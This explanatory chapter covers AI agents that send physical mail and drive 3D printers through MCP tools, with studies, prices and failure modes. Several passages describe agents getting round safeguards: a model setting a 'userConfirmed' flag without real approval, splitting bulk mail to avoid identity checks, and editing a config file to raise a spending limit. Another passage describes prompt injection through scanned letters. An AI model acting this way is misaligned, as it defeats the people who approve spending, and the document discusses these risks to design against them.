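Three features of the current version are useful for tools that act on the world:

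- **Questions during a call.** A server can reply that it needs more information before it goes ahead. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate shows a server that returns the question "Delete 3 files?" The client puts the question to the user and sends the original call again with the answer attached. A server that sells something could use this to confirm the price.
- **Work that spans several calls.** Since there is no session, a shopping server might create a basket and return its identifier, which the model has to include each time it adds an item. The server should check on every call that this customer may use that basket. If the customer has two baskets, however, the model could still choose the wrong one.
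- **Long jobs.** An optional extension called Tasks lets a server return a reference to a job at once. The client can then use the reference to check on progress or request cancellation. A 3D print that takes six hours would fit this pattern.

A server can attach notes about a tool's behaviour, for example that it only reads data, but Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat these notes as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and some applications omit the approval step.

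### A shared standard

Anthropic's competitors adopted MCP within months. OpenAI did so in March 2025, and Google announced its support in April. This made the N + M calculation realistic, because a company could now reach users of several rival assistants by writing one server.

In December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. Anthropic had co-founded the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Companies that built products on MCP no longer had to rely on a standard owned by one of the competing laboratories.

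The current specification dates from July 2026, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls it the fifth release. Some of its changes break older software, so a new server and an old client may need a compatibility layer between them. To make later changes less disruptive, the maintainers now promise to announce a feature's removal at least twelve months in advance.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits for building clients and servers. This suggests heavy use among programmers, but it isn't a count of developers or tools, because automated systems can download the same kit many times. Anthropic's directory for Claude listed just over 950 servers on the same date, and Anthropic said millions of people used them every day.

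ChatGPT's later app system also uses MCP. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside MCP servers in September 2025 and introduced apps the following month. An app supplies tools to the model and can also show an interactive panel, such as a map or a playlist, inside the conversation. The company that offers the app runs an MCP server instead of providing the manifest and OpenAPI specification that a 2023 plugin needed.

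MCP has since gained a standard extension for such panels, called MCP Apps. A server declares its panels in advance so the host can inspect them, and the host displays them in an isolated frame. When a user presses a button in a panel, the resulting action goes through the same consent checks as a tool call from the model. A service that takes orders could show the user a form with the recipient and price already filled in, which is easier to check than a line of JSON.

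### What 177,436 public tools can do

Developers publish many MCP servers openly, so researchers can examine what agents are equipped to do. The earlier figures on reading and action tools come from the largest such study, which Stein published in March 2026.

Stein searched GitHub, where programmers share code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, the site's form of bookmark. He added servers from Smithery, a public directory, and checked the results against two well-known lists. This produced 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates and projects without stars, and using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to filter out documentation and unrelated code, he had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created from November 2024 to February 2026.

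The same model then used each tool's name, description and inputs to classify whether it reads, analyses or acts, and what kind of work it supports. For the kind of work, Stein used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 18,796 work tasks. The full catalogue was too long for the model's context, so the model first chose one of 12 broad fields, then a group of tasks within it, then a single task. Stein separately classified each server by whether it gives access to a narrow setting, such as one company's API, or an open one, such as the whole web.

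Stein had 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning classify samples of 100 items each without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time when classifying items as reading, analysis or action, and 78% of the time when classifying them by broad field of work. Because most tools are for software, people would often agree on the field by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which allows for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.7 for the first classification but only 0.32 for the second. The results on action tools are therefore based on more reliable labels than the results on fields of work.

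To estimate use, Stein collected monthly downloads from NPM and PyPI, the standard public libraries for JavaScript and Python software. These covered 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth. The main results were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Public tools, January 2025 to February 2026 | About 4,900 to 177,000 |
| Monthly downloads over the same period | 80,000 to 14 million |
| Software and IT | 67% of tools, 90% of server downloads |
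| Business, finance and customer service | 18% of tools, 5% of server downloads |
| Action tools' share of downloads, November 2024 to February 2026 | 27% to 65% |
| The same share for tools from registered companies | 21% to 71% |
| Share of downloads for servers with open settings | 41% to 50% |
| Servers that can make payments, January 2025 to February 2026 | 47 to 1,578 |

In a shorter summary from Stein's institute, the rise in action tools starts at 24%, which makes little difference to the trend. The counting method matters more. Stein had download counts for whole servers, so he treated each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has nine tools that write files and one that reads them, each installation adds nine action uses and one reading use, even if the agent only ever reads.

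On NPM, the top 13 servers, 1% of those with data, accounted for 79% of all downloads. The rise to 65% therefore reflects the popularity of a few servers, and Stein notes that misclassifying some of them could affect the results. The rise does not show that developers mostly write action tools, which made up 36% of those published.

Programmers also used AI to build many of the servers. Stein looked for traces such as commit messages that credit an AI coding program, and found them in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. The true share is probably higher, because code copied from a chat window leaves no trace. Anyone who has a device with a documented API can now have AI write much of the connecting code.

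#### Tools with physical effects

Stein's scheme has a class for these, "physical extensions", as one of seven kinds of action tool. Its examples are a robotic arm, laboratory tools in a factory and a robot in an open environment. He also mentions drone navigation among the few public servers for high-stakes work outside finance. The counts by field of work suggest that tools for physical industries are scarce:

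| Field of work | Servers | Tools | Share of all tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and agricultural processes | 59 | 664 | 0.4% |
| Transport and logistics | 190 | 1,358 | 0.8% |
| Infrastructure and engineering projects | 114 | 1,450 | 0.8% |
| Energy and power systems | 19 | 199 | 0.1% |

Each field accounts for less than 1% of server downloads, but a tool's field of work is a poor guide to whether it has physical effects. Many logistics tools may only track parcels, and a tool that controls a household lamp could easily be classified under IT.

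The "physical extensions" class is also narrower than the term "actuator" as used here. Stein instructed the classifying model to put third-party services under "software extensions" and phone calls under "human interaction". Tools that order a printed letter through a company's API or hire a courier would probably count as software extensions, although both lead to physical work.

#### What the figures leave out

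The study covers public repositories, so it misses the private tools that companies write for their own systems. A factory that connects an agent to its machines has little reason to publish the code. Stein describes his results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

Stein cautions that the data may mainly show which tools developers are trying out, because downloads measure installations, not calls. IT tools made up 90% of downloads but about 80% of actual use on Smithery, which supports his view that downloads overrepresent programmers.

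Public tools can still be an early sign of what ordinary users will get. Somebody published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024, months before Anthropic (April 2025) and OpenAI (August 2025) added their own calendar tools. Stein expects the method to lose its value if agents start writing their own tools as they need them.

For services such as postal mail, the biggest gap in Stein's download figures may be remote servers. Users connect to these by entering an address or choosing from a directory, without installing anything, so a company could print thousands of letters for agents through a remote server and add no downloads to the figures.

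## Sending physical mail

A *print-and-mail API* lets a program send a physical letter by submitting a document and an address. The company that runs the API prints the document, puts it in an envelope, pays the postage and hands it to the postal service. Such services existed years before language models could order letters through them. The API reference of Lob, an American provider, contains sample records from 2017. Lob presents its service as a way for businesses to send postcards, letters and checks directly from their customer databases.

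A language model can fill in the sender, recipient and document from a conversation, much as a billing program fills them in from its records. Connecting a model to Lob therefore takes little more than a tool description and a host program that holds the account's key. *Built for Autonomous AI Agents* describes such a connection at Thanks.io, a direct-mail company that offers agents its mail API through an MCP server.

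### From a request to a mailbox

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to write to a former landlord about an unreturned deposit and to post the letter. The assistant has tools from PostalForm, a mail service that accepts orders from agents. The model writes the letter and places it in a call like this one, slightly simplified:

```json
{
  "name": "postalform.create_letter_order_draft",
  "arguments": {
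    "sender": "The tenant's name and address",
    "recipient": "The landlord's name and address",
    "letter": {"title": "Return of deposit", "body": "Dear Mr Hale, ..."},
    "request_id": "3f0c2a7e-91d4-4b6a-8e25-7c1d9b40e6aa"
  }
}
```

PostalForm turns the text into a PDF and returns an order number, a price and a link to a payment page. It prints nothing until someone pays. It cannot detect an error such as the model writing $1,900 when the tenant's deposit was $900.

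Some drafting errors happen because the model chooses the wrong tool. PostAgent, a similar service, has one tool for finished letters and another for templates with blanks to fill, both described on Glama, a directory of MCP servers. If the model sends a template to the tool for finished letters, PostAgent prints the placeholders unfilled, and the landlord receives a letter that begins "Dear {{name}}".

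If the tenant already has a document, such as a signed form, the host program uploads the PDF, and the model refers to it by a short code that PostalForm returns. PostalForm checks whether the file can be printed safely before it creates an order. It also tells agents not to retype a document as a new letter when an upload fails, since the tenant would then be posting something other than what they signed. PostAgent adds a blank first page to every PDF to leave room for the recipient's address, so a one-page document becomes two pages, which can raise the price.

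The model can use the address the tenant typed or call PostalForm's address search. The search sometimes returns a whole building, and the model then has to search again for the flat. According to *PostalForm Send Mail*, browse.sh's instructions for agents that use the service, an order with only the building's code passes the first check but fails after payment and gets stuck.

Lob lets each customer choose how strictly it checks addresses. Lob's *Managing mail settings* explains that the strict level accepts only US addresses that Lob and the US Postal Service (USPS) consider deliverable. The normal level also accepts addresses with a missing or incorrect flat number, and the relaxed level accepts everything. None of these levels can establish that the intended recipient still lives at the address, so a stranger may open the letter.

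PostalForm can fill in US tax forms, including one that reports a contractor's earnings and includes their tax number. The model enters the contractor's address on the form and the envelope address separately. PostalForm mails the form to the envelope address and does not correct it to match the address on the form, so a mix-up between two contractors could send one person's tax number to the other.

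PostalForm and PostAgent then quote a price for free. In browse.sh's tests, PostalForm quoted $3.40 for a one-page black-and-white letter and $14.40 for the same letter by certified mail with a return receipt. PostAgent holds its price for 15 minutes, so a user who takes longer to approve the letter will need a new quote.

The tenant should now check the document, both addresses, the mailing options and the price. PostalForm advises developers to require approval for every call to its server. One of PostAgent's payment tools has a required input called "userConfirmed", which the model may set to true only after a person has agreed. But the model fills in that field itself, so it shows only that the model reported an approval. PostalForm describes a similar field in its open-source server, *agent-mail-mcp*, as a soft guard and not proof that a human approved payment.

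After payment, the model doesn't need to supply anything else. PostalForm passes the order to a printing partner, often Lob, which uses a network of commercial printers. Lob's standard production time is two business days. The printer then hands the letter to USPS, and the model can check the order's status through PostalForm.

The statuses are easy to misread. At PostalForm, a "completed" checkout means that the service has accepted the payment arrangement, but a model that sees "completed" might tell the tenant that the letter is on its way. The status "letter_created" is an internal step, and even a tracking number does not prove that USPS has the letter. Ordinary first-class letters may have no tracking, as at mailbox.bot, another service for agents, which sends photographs of the job instead. RobotPostal's *Agent Skill* also promises proof photos. Such photos can show what was mailed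 but not who received it.

Moltpost, which sells postcards, accepts payment in digital currency, but it uses a test network for the transfer by default. It marks orders paid for on that network as "sent" but never prints them, so an agent that doesn't change the default would wrongly report that a postcard had been sent.

### Payment by a person or by the agent

When a person pays, the agent prepares the order and sends them a link to a checkout page, usually run by the payments company Stripe. The person sees the order there and enters a card number to pay, so the agent never handles the card. Unpaid orders expire, which takes 24 hours on Moltpost.

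Direct payment by an agent uses a status code that web servers have long had in reserve, 402, "Payment Required". Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments* describes the sequence, which is the same for two competing protocols, x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol:

1. The agent's software sends an order without paying.
2. The server replies with code 402 and states the amount, what to pay for and where to send the money.
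3. The agent's software arranges the payment and sends the same order again with proof attached.
4. The server checks the proof and accepts the order.

With x402, the mail services accept USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The agent's wallet signs a permission to transfer an exact amount to the seller. The Machine Payments Protocol can also use a *shared payment token* from Stripe, which draws on the buyer's card or wallet. The agent requests a token for one seller, with the amount and expiry date given in PostAgent's quote.

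The token is safer for the buyer than an x402 signature. Each covers a single amount, but an agent that controls a wallet can keep signing x402 payments until the money runs out, so it makes sense to keep only a small balance there. The 402 reply includes the price before any money moves, so the host program can also compare it with a limit and refuse to sign. PostalForm recommends enforcing such limits outside the model's prompt, where neither text on a web page nor a mistake by the model can change them.

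The services disagree on which payment method should come first. PostalForm treats the checkout page as the safe default, and its ChatGPT plugin gives the model no tool for paying. PostAgent calls the checkout page the "last-resort" method and prefers x402. Moltpost's smallest postcard costs $4.99 by card and $4.30 in USDC, a 14% discount that Moltpost attributes to avoiding card fees. This gives its customers a small financial reason to remove the person from the payment.

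| | Person pays at a checkout page | Agent pays directly |
|---|---|---|
| Last check before printing | The person sees the order and the total | Whatever the host program enforces |
| What the agent holds | A link | A wallet or a token |
| Suits | Occasional letters from a chat assistant | Automated work with an agreed budget |
| Typical failure | Nobody opens the link | The agent pays for the wrong letter |

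PostalForm collects the money for a card payment after authorization, so it may report that a payment is authorized while the "is_paid" field is still false. A model that checked only that field might ask the tenant to pay again. If an agent's payment is interrupted, PostalForm tells the agent to resend the same proof or wait, and blocks other payment methods until the outcome is clear.

### Spending limits and identity checks

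The services differ widely in what they demand of a customer.

| Service | Limits on spending or volume | Checks on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| PostalForm | 10 unpaid orders an hour from one internet address; spending limits left to the owner | No account; an email address for direct payment |
| PostAgent | Bulk mailings of up to 500 recipients | Identity check on the paying wallet for bulk mail |
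| mailbox.bot | Prepaid credits, a cost cap per request, a ceiling per transaction and a daily cap | Email and phone; a USPS form to rent a mailing address |
| Postals | 50 cards a day by default | An API key |
| Moltpost | Unpaid orders lapse after 24 hours | No account |

Mailbox.bot has the most complete set of controls. An agent can see the credit balance but cannot buy more credits. If the owner connects an assistant by signing in, the owner must approve each real letter in a dashboard before it is sent. A developer who uses an API key can have the same approval step turned on, and the software can set a maximum cost for each request. The agent can also practice with a free test key, which doesn't print any letters.

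PostAgent requires an identity check for bulk mail, but an agent can avoid it by sending letters one at a time. In June 2026 the company had not yet opened the process for verifying wallets, so its bulk tool refused everyone, and the tool's description told the agent to send the letters individually instead. Reaching 500 recipients this way takes more calls and more payments, but the repetition is little obstacle to an agent.

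Postals, which sells postcards written by a robotic pen, enforces its daily limit through a setting on the customer's computer. When an agent reaches the limit, the error message includes the name of the setting that would raise it. The installation guide, reproduced in Claude Code Marketplaces' *Postals Mcp*, suggests asking a coding agent to edit the file that contains these settings. The same agent could presumably use the error message to raise the limit, although the change would apply only after a restart. The limit therefore protects better against a runaway loop than against an agent that would change the setting to finish its task.

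Renting an address from mailbox.bot requires more proof of identity than sending a letter from an address does. On Moltpost, the sender's address is optional. The other services in the table ask for one, but an address check confirms only that the address exists, not that the sender lives there.

### The cost of ten letters

Lob's *Pricing details* lists a black-and-white first-class letter at $1.066 on the Developer plan, which has no monthly fee, and each additional page at $0.101. The price includes paper, envelope and postage. A five-page letter therefore costs

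$1.066 + 4 × $0.101 = $1.47,

and ten of them cost $14.70. If the layout puts the address on a page of its own, each letter has six pages and the total is $15.71. Certified mail adds $6.95 per letter, which raises the five-page batch to $84.20. With an electronic return receipt as well, it comes to $113.30.

Other services charge more for the same batch. PostalForm's figure below uses the formula that browse.sh reports. The formula counts an inserted address page and matches the $3.40 quote for one page in browse.sh's test. The figures for DocuPost, another mail company, come from xpay's *DocuPost* (2026).

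| Service | One five-page letter | Ten letters |
|---|---|---|
| Lob, Developer plan | $1.066 + 4 × $0.101 = $1.47 | $14.70 |
| DocuPost | $0.95 + 5 × $0.30 = $2.45 | $24.50 |
| mailbox.bot | $2.00 + 4 × $0.40 = $3.60, plus any extra postage | $36.00 or more |
| PostalForm | $3.00 + 6 × $0.20 = $4.20 | $42.00 |

PostalForm costs more than Lob partly because it is more convenient, since Lob requires an account and some programming. DocuPost's base price does not include first-class post, and xpay's automated summary gets the price of the upgrade wrong. The summary's table lists it at $10 per letter, but the text xpay copied from DocuPost's own page lists it at 20 cents and gives $10 as the price of certified mail on the next line. An agent that relied on the table would expect to pay $124.50 for a first-class batch that costs $26.50. Agents should therefore show users only the service's own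 quote for the actual document.

### Lost confirmations and duplicate letters

Suppose a company's agent orders 1,000 letters, with a separate request for each. The mail service accepts them all, but 2% of its confirmations get lost, so the agent's software receives no reply for 20 letters. The software cannot tell whether those requests never arrived or were accepted and only the replies were lost, so it sends them again.

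Without further precautions, the service treats each retry as a new order and prints 1,020 letters. If 2% of the replies to retries are also lost, the expected number of duplicates rises slightly to 1,000 × (0.02 + 0.02² + …) ≈ 20.4. Never retrying would avoid the duplicates, but if a request was actually lost, its letter would not be sent.

An *idempotency key* solves this. It is a label that the software attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. The service records each label it receives, and when one is repeated, it returns the original order instead of creating another. With working keys, the 20 retries produce 20 confirmations and no extra letters. The "request_id" in the tenant's letter serves this purpose.

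The 20 duplicate letters would cost only $17.92. A batch of 1,000 exceeds the 500 mailings a month allowed on Lob's Developer plan, and the next plan charges $0.896 for a one-page letter. The harm depends on the contents. Customers are more likely to mind a second demand for payment than a second copy of a newsletter. Lob also prints checks, so a duplicate check could pay somebody twice.

Keys stop working in several ordinary ways:

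- **The key expires.** Lob remembers a key for 24 hours, as does the mail company Stannp, according to Stannp's *Idempotency Keys*. An agent that resumes a failed job two days later will create new letters.
- **The text changes.** Stannp's *Direct mail API guide* explains that the service recognises only identical requests as repeats. A model that writes the letter afresh for the retry, with one word different, has placed a second order.
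- **The reply looks like an error.** Stannp returns the original response to a repeated request, but with status 409, a code that programs commonly treat as a failure. A careless host program could tell the model that the order had failed.
- **Two letters share a key.** If an agent sends a letter to one person and reuses the "request_id" for another, PostalForm returns the first order. browse.sh warns that the second person gets nothing, and the agent sees what looks like success.

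All four are easier to avoid if the host program, rather than the model, handles the key. The program can create one key per letter, save it with the exact request before sending, and resend both unchanged. Lob suggests using a random string, but it also accepts a key built from something the business already tracks, such as a customer number and a date. That kind of key still works if the agent loses track of its progress and restarts the whole job within the day.

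### Scheduling and cancelling

Most orders wait in a queue before printing, which leaves a last chance to catch mistakes. Customers with new Lob accounts can cancel a letter for free within four hours. Those on the more expensive plans can set this period anywhere from zero to three days. Once it ends, Lob has sent the order to its printers and will not cancel it.

A customer can also schedule a letter up to 180 days ahead and cancel it at any time before the sending date. According to Lob's *Override cancellation window*, this date replaces the normal cancellation period. An agent can use a later date to give people more time to object, for example by scheduling every letter for Thursday so that somebody can read the batch on Wednesday. But setting the date a minute ahead removes the normal four-hour period, and Lob suggests doing this for urgent mail. A cautious developer would leave the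 sending date out of the tool's inputs or have the host program reject dates that are too soon.

Lob's daily production cutoff is 10 a.m. Pacific time, so a one-hour cancellation period moves the effective cutoff to 9 a.m.

Agents can cancel a mailbox.bot order while its status is "submitted", and the service returns the credits. PostalForm's customers have to write to its support address to cancel, and browse.sh describes the time available as tight. PostAgent prints through Lob, but none of its 13 tools can cancel an order, and it tells users that mail is irreversible once submitted. A letter from the same printer can therefore be cancellable for hours or not at all, depending on which company took the order.

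PostAgent also has a tool for checking the progress of a bulk mailing, which is labelled read-only. But Glama's review found that the first status check after the printer validates the addresses also releases the letters for posting. Waghmare and Sufi found tools mislabelled in the same way elsewhere. If a host program lets read-only tools run without approval, the model could release up to 500 letters by checking their status. The customer would already have paid by then, and as of June 2026 PostAgent had not yet opened bulk mail to anyone, so the flaw was still harmless.

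### How mail differs from email

An email costs almost nothing to send, so an agent that goes wrong can send thousands before anyone notices the expense. On Lob's Startup plan, 1,000 one-page letters cost $896 on top of a $260 monthly fee. That price discourages careless bulk mail and makes a spending cap a fairly good limit on volume, but it does little to prevent a single harmful letter.

Mail is also slow. LetterStream, another American mail company, produces a first-class letter within two business days and estimates delivery in three to seven. If the tenant's letter names the wrong sum, nobody can recall it in the meantime, and the landlord's reply may arrive two weeks later, long after the conversation that produced the letter has ended.

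Certified mail gives the sender a mailing receipt and access to delivery information, according to USPS's *First-Class Letters*. Contracts and laws sometimes require notice by certified mail because the sender may later have to show that the letter was sent and when it arrived. The receipt is evidence about the envelope, not its contents. Certified mail makes the tenant's demand more useful if it is correct, but the tenant will find it harder to disown if it is wrong. PostalForm offers certified letters but forbids customers from using its service for process serving, the formal delivery of court papers.

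Postcards have no envelope, so Moltpost gives agents a long list of things to keep off them, including passwords, diagnoses and court cases. It also asks the agent to consider whether the recipient, not just the sender, would mind a postman or flatmate reading the message. Moltpost itself may use customers' cards in its promotional material unless the order includes an optional privacy setting, so an agent that fills in only the required fields leaves the card available for that use.

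A recipient can hardly tell whether a person or a model wrote a letter. Postals sells the appearance of personal attention. Its robots write with real pens in handwriting styles such as Joyful Jennifer, and a companion tool drafts the message. Its documentation recommends a warm message that "feels human, not mass-mailed". In its sample text, a pool salesman says he drove past the house and pictured a pool in the garden, but in the workflow Postals describes, software found the house in satellite images. The recipient could reasonably conclude from such a card that a person had looked at the house.

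Models can also receive text by mail. Mailbox.bot scans incoming post and converts it to text for the agent, with a warning to treat that text as untrusted. An attacker can put a prompt injection in a paper letter, just as in a web page, for the price of postage.

### Evidence of use

Postals gives the most specific account of how people use these services. It says that pool builders run agents that scan satellite images for houses without pools, generate a picture of each garden with a pool in it, and post a card to the owner. It claims that these builders close five-figure deals every week, and that people open handwritten mail five to ten times as often as printed mail. It names no customers and gives no data for either claim. The same documentation describes the website where customers would get a key as "coming soon", which makes it harder to believe that the service is already widely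 used.

There is better evidence that the connections work. The browse.sh instructions mark both PostalForm quotes as verified, along with two of the error messages that PostalForm's server returns. This establishes that an agent can get a price, but not that it can get a letter delivered.

The number of services is a poor measure of demand because a new service can use an existing company's printing and delivery, as PostAgent does with Lob's. PostalForm's rules prohibit spam, harassment and illegal content, the obvious ways to abuse cheap automated letters. The rules show that the company anticipated these abuses, but not how often they have happened.

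## Making objects with a 3D printer

A mail company prints an agent's letter on machines the customer never has to set up, but a 3D printer often belongs to the user, and the software around the model has to work out the printer's every movement. Most home 3D printers use *fused deposition modelling* (FDM), in which a heated nozzle moves over a flat bed and builds the object from thin layers of melted plastic. The plastic comes as *filament*, a thin strand wound on a spool.

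Schendel's *AI & 3D Printing* (2024) recounts how a student in early 2023 had ChatGPT write some homework and then used a 3D printer to write it out like a manuscript. That printer only had to trace letters, but to make an object, the model's text has to describe a shape exactly enough for a machine to build it.

### From a description to a shape

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a plate 40 mm long, 20 mm wide and 3 mm thick, with a 5 mm bolt hole in the middle. The request goes through six steps.

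| Step | Result | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A request with dimensions | The user leaves out a measurement |
| Shape | Design code or a mesh of triangles | The hole is in the wrong place |
| Printability check | A shape the printer can build, perhaps turned on its side | Part of the shape has nothing beneath it |
| Slicing | Layers and machine instructions | The settings are for another plastic or nozzle |
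| Printer API | A file on the printer and a command to start | The last print is still on the bed |
| Printing | The finished part | The first layer comes loose |

After the printer finishes, somebody has to take the part off the bed. If the part belongs to something larger, a person or a robot has to assemble it with the other parts.

For the shape, a model usually writes code for *CAD* (computer-aided design) software. In OpenSCAD, a free CAD language, the plate takes four lines:

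```
difference() {
  cube([40, 20, 3]);
  translate([20, 10, -1]) cylinder(h = 5, d = 5, $fn = 64);
}
```

The second line makes the plate. The third makes a cylinder, which `difference()` cuts out of the plate. The cylinder starts a millimetre below the plate and ends a millimetre above it, so the hole goes all the way through.

OpenSCAD can export the result as a *mesh*, a surface made of triangles, usually in STL format. This mesh has about 270 triangles, mostly because the code approximates the round hole with 64 sides. The model can widen the hole by changing one number in the code, but to do so in the mesh it would have to move 128 points and keep them in two circles.

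*Text-To-CAD Is Getting More Real, But It's Not There Yet* (2026), an article on the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo, calls having a language model write CAD code the most practical approach so far. It can work surprisingly well for brackets, boxes, knobs and adapters, which follow simple geometric rules. One popular choice is CadQuery, which uses Python and can save STEP files. These files store true surfaces and edges instead of triangles, so an engineer can keep editing the part in other CAD software.

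A mesh is good enough for a figurine that nobody needs to edit. *I Wrote an MCP Server for My 3D Printer* (Lydon) describes a hobbyist's tool that turns a picture into a printable mesh in 5 to 15 minutes. The language model only has to call the tool, and a separate image-to-3D model generates the mesh on a small home computer. The mesh has 80,000 faces by default.

Correct code can still produce a useless part. A hole exactly 5 mm wide may be too tight for a 5 mm bolt, and only the user knows whether the bolt should slide or grip. Fabbaloo's example prompt specifies a 0.4 mm nozzle, no supports and 0.2 mm of clearance, but a user who can write that already knows a good deal about printing. An experienced designer would ask what load the part has to carry and which dimensions can change. Fabbaloo finds that current systems do not yet ask such questions reliably, so a person still needs to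 review the design.

### Slicing and one line of G-code

A *slicer* is a program that cuts the shape into layers and plans the nozzle's path through each one. At 0.2 mm per layer, the plate has 15 layers. The slicer writes the path in *G-code*, the line-by-line instruction language of most 3D printers and machine tools. If the nozzle is at X = 20 mm and Y = 50 mm and the filament counter is at zero, a line might look like this:

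```
G1 X120 Y50 E3.326 F1800
```

G1 means a straight move. The nozzle travels to X = 120 mm while Y stays at 50 mm, so it draws a line 100 mm long. F1800 sets the speed at 1,800 mm per minute, or 30 mm per second. E3.326 makes the printer feed filament until the counter reaches 3.326 mm.

The slicer gets that last number from the size of the track. If the track is 0.4 mm wide and 0.2 mm high, and we treat it as a rectangular bar, its volume is

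100 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 mm³.

Filament is commonly 1.75 mm thick, so its cross-section is π × 0.875² ≈ 2.405 mm². The printer therefore needs

8 ÷ 2.405 ≈ 3.33 mm

of filament. Printers often treat E as a running total, so a second track of the same length would end at E6.652. If a model dropped the first line while copying the file, the printer would push out both lines' plastic during the second move.

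Printed solid, the little plate contains about 2,340 mm³ of plastic, or 29 metres of track. A slicer can calculate all of it in moments and gives the same answer every time. A language model would have to write each coordinate and running total as text, and a single error could spoil the part, so models usually leave G-code to the slicer.

The slicer still needs settings, such as the layer height and how solid to make the inside, and some users ask a chatbot for them. In *Programming Manufacturing Robots with Imperfect AI*, Samani and Atkeson (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro for one orientation and one set of settings for each of 100 simple shapes from an online collection. They scored the answers with a program that estimates quality, time and cost from the nozzle's path. The chatbots' typical answer scored better than the defaults, but the program flagged 15% of each chatbot's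 answers as likely to fail, compared with 6% for the default settings and original orientation.

Samani and Atkeson then gave a model a smaller job. Their scoring program tested some settings and listed the problems, GPT-5.2 chose one problem and suggested up to two changes, and an ordinary optimisation program used the suggestions to pick the next settings to test. After 40 rounds, this method had the best score on 78% of the shapes, and the scoring program flagged none of its answers. The optimiser without GPT-5.2 also had no flagged answers but was best on only 7%. This suggests that the scoring program explains why neither method's answers were flagged as likely failures, and that GPT-5.2's advice explains most of the gain in quality. But the same scoring program was used both to guide the search and to score the results, and the researchers did not print the parts, so the ranking might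 change on a real printer.

### The first attempts with ChatGPT

Some early users asked ChatGPT to produce 3D-printing files directly, without the specialised software. Schendel reports that the YouTuber Andrew Sink asked it for an STL file and got disappointing results, and that the channel 3D Musketeers tried and failed to print a test cube from its G-code. ChatGPT could not write anything as long as a slicer's usual output. Schendel warned that text that only resembles G-code could damage the printer or injure someone.

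Jignasu, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Foundational AI Models for Additive Manufacturing*, tested six models more systematically, using slicer-generated G-code for a cube, a cylinder and an S-shape. In the easiest test, they replaced one G1 with the invalid command G13 in a 204-line file. GPT-4 found the error at once, and Claude 2 found it after a hint that one command was invalid. GPT-3.5 mistook a valid line for the error because it contained a negative filament value, which makes the printer pull filament back to stop it dripping. Google's Bard confidently gave a wrong answer. StarCoder did not understand the task, and the file was too long for Llama 2.

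The models did worse when they had to change the shape. Jignasu and colleagues asked them to move each object 10 mm along the X axis and 20 mm along the Y axis, which only requires adding 10 to every X value and 20 to every Y value. Claude 2 produced complete outlines but left out some of the S-shape's interior, while GPT-4 failed to fill in the whole cylinder. Nearly all the models failed at rotation by 45 degrees. File length was part of the problem, because the researchers had to give GPT-4 its files in 500-line pieces.

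Bard got closest on rotation by avoiding the arithmetic. Its answer was to put G68, a command that rotates the printer's coordinates, before the original file and G69 after it. This rotated the shape perfectly, although not all printers accept these commands. The introduction to G-code that Jignasu and colleagues gave every model contained an error. It described M109 as the command for the bed's temperature, but on most 3D printers M109 heats the nozzle.

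### AgentsCAD and LLM-ADAM

Two systems from 2026 get better results, partly because they leave the model less to calculate. AgentsCAD works on the shape before slicing, and LLM-ADAM checks the G-code afterwards.

George, Keefe and colleagues (2026), in *AgentsCAD*, address *overhangs*, surfaces that lean out too far for the layer below to support them. The usual limit is about 45 degrees from vertical. A slicer can detect an overhang and add temporary supports, but it does not redesign the part. AgentsCAD does so in five main stages:

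1. Ordinary software reads a STEP file, measures each face and records which faces touch.
2. A rule finds the overhangs, so the language model cannot miss or invent one.
3. A smaller neural network labels each face, for example as part of a pocket or a slot. It was right about 85% of faces in a separate test.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 considers turning the whole part first, then changing its shape. CAD software carries out the changes.
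5. GPT-4o looks at pictures of the new shape and answers questions about it.

The main test was a birdhouse with two round, horizontal holes. The top of such a hole is an overhang, because the printer must close a curved ceiling over empty space. Claude evaluated several orientations and recommended one, but another component overrode that recommendation with a rule of thumb for round holes. Turning the birdhouse made one hole vertical. AgentsCAD reshaped the other into a teardrop with a pointed top, so that each layer would extend only slightly beyond the one below. A final calculation showed no overhangs that needed attention, and the part had lost 0.75% of its volume. GPT-4o could not answer two of the questions because the pictures were not detailed enough.

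Early versions had no geometry tools, and the model regularly got rotations wrong. In one case it proposed +45 degrees where the part needed −30, and confidently stated that the result had no overhangs. George and colleagues added one tool that calculates the right angle and another that counts the overhangs after a rotation, and these errors no longer appeared in their tests. A single birdhouse is weak evidence that the whole system works, but the rotation errors are a convincing reason to use software tools for the geometry.

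George and colleagues also describe RocketSmith, an agent system that designs model rockets and prepares the parts for printing. Its developers built and launched four of the rockets, and recovered two in good enough condition to fly again.

*LLM-ADAM* (Eslaminia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) checks G-code for settings that would produce a bad part. One model extracts values such as temperatures and speeds from the file, and another extracts the recommended ranges from the manuals for the printer and plastic. Ordinary software then calculates how far each value lies outside its range, as a share of the range's width. If a manual recommends 190 to 220 °C and the file sets 235 °C, the deviation is 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5. A third model reads the table of deviations and parts of the G-code, then predicts whether the print will be sound or have one of four defects: too little plastic, too much plastic, warped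 corners or stray threads.

The researchers printed 200 parts on two kinds of printer in two plastics and labelled each by inspection. To make the test hard, they included some files with odd settings that produced good parts, and some that combined settings whose effects were difficult to predict. The best version of LLM-ADAM classified 87.5% correctly, compared with 59.5% for the best single model.

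Eslaminia and colleagues attribute this gain to the division of work. That is plausible, but the single model received only the shortened G-code, while LLM-ADAM also had the manuals, so part of the difference may come from the extra information.

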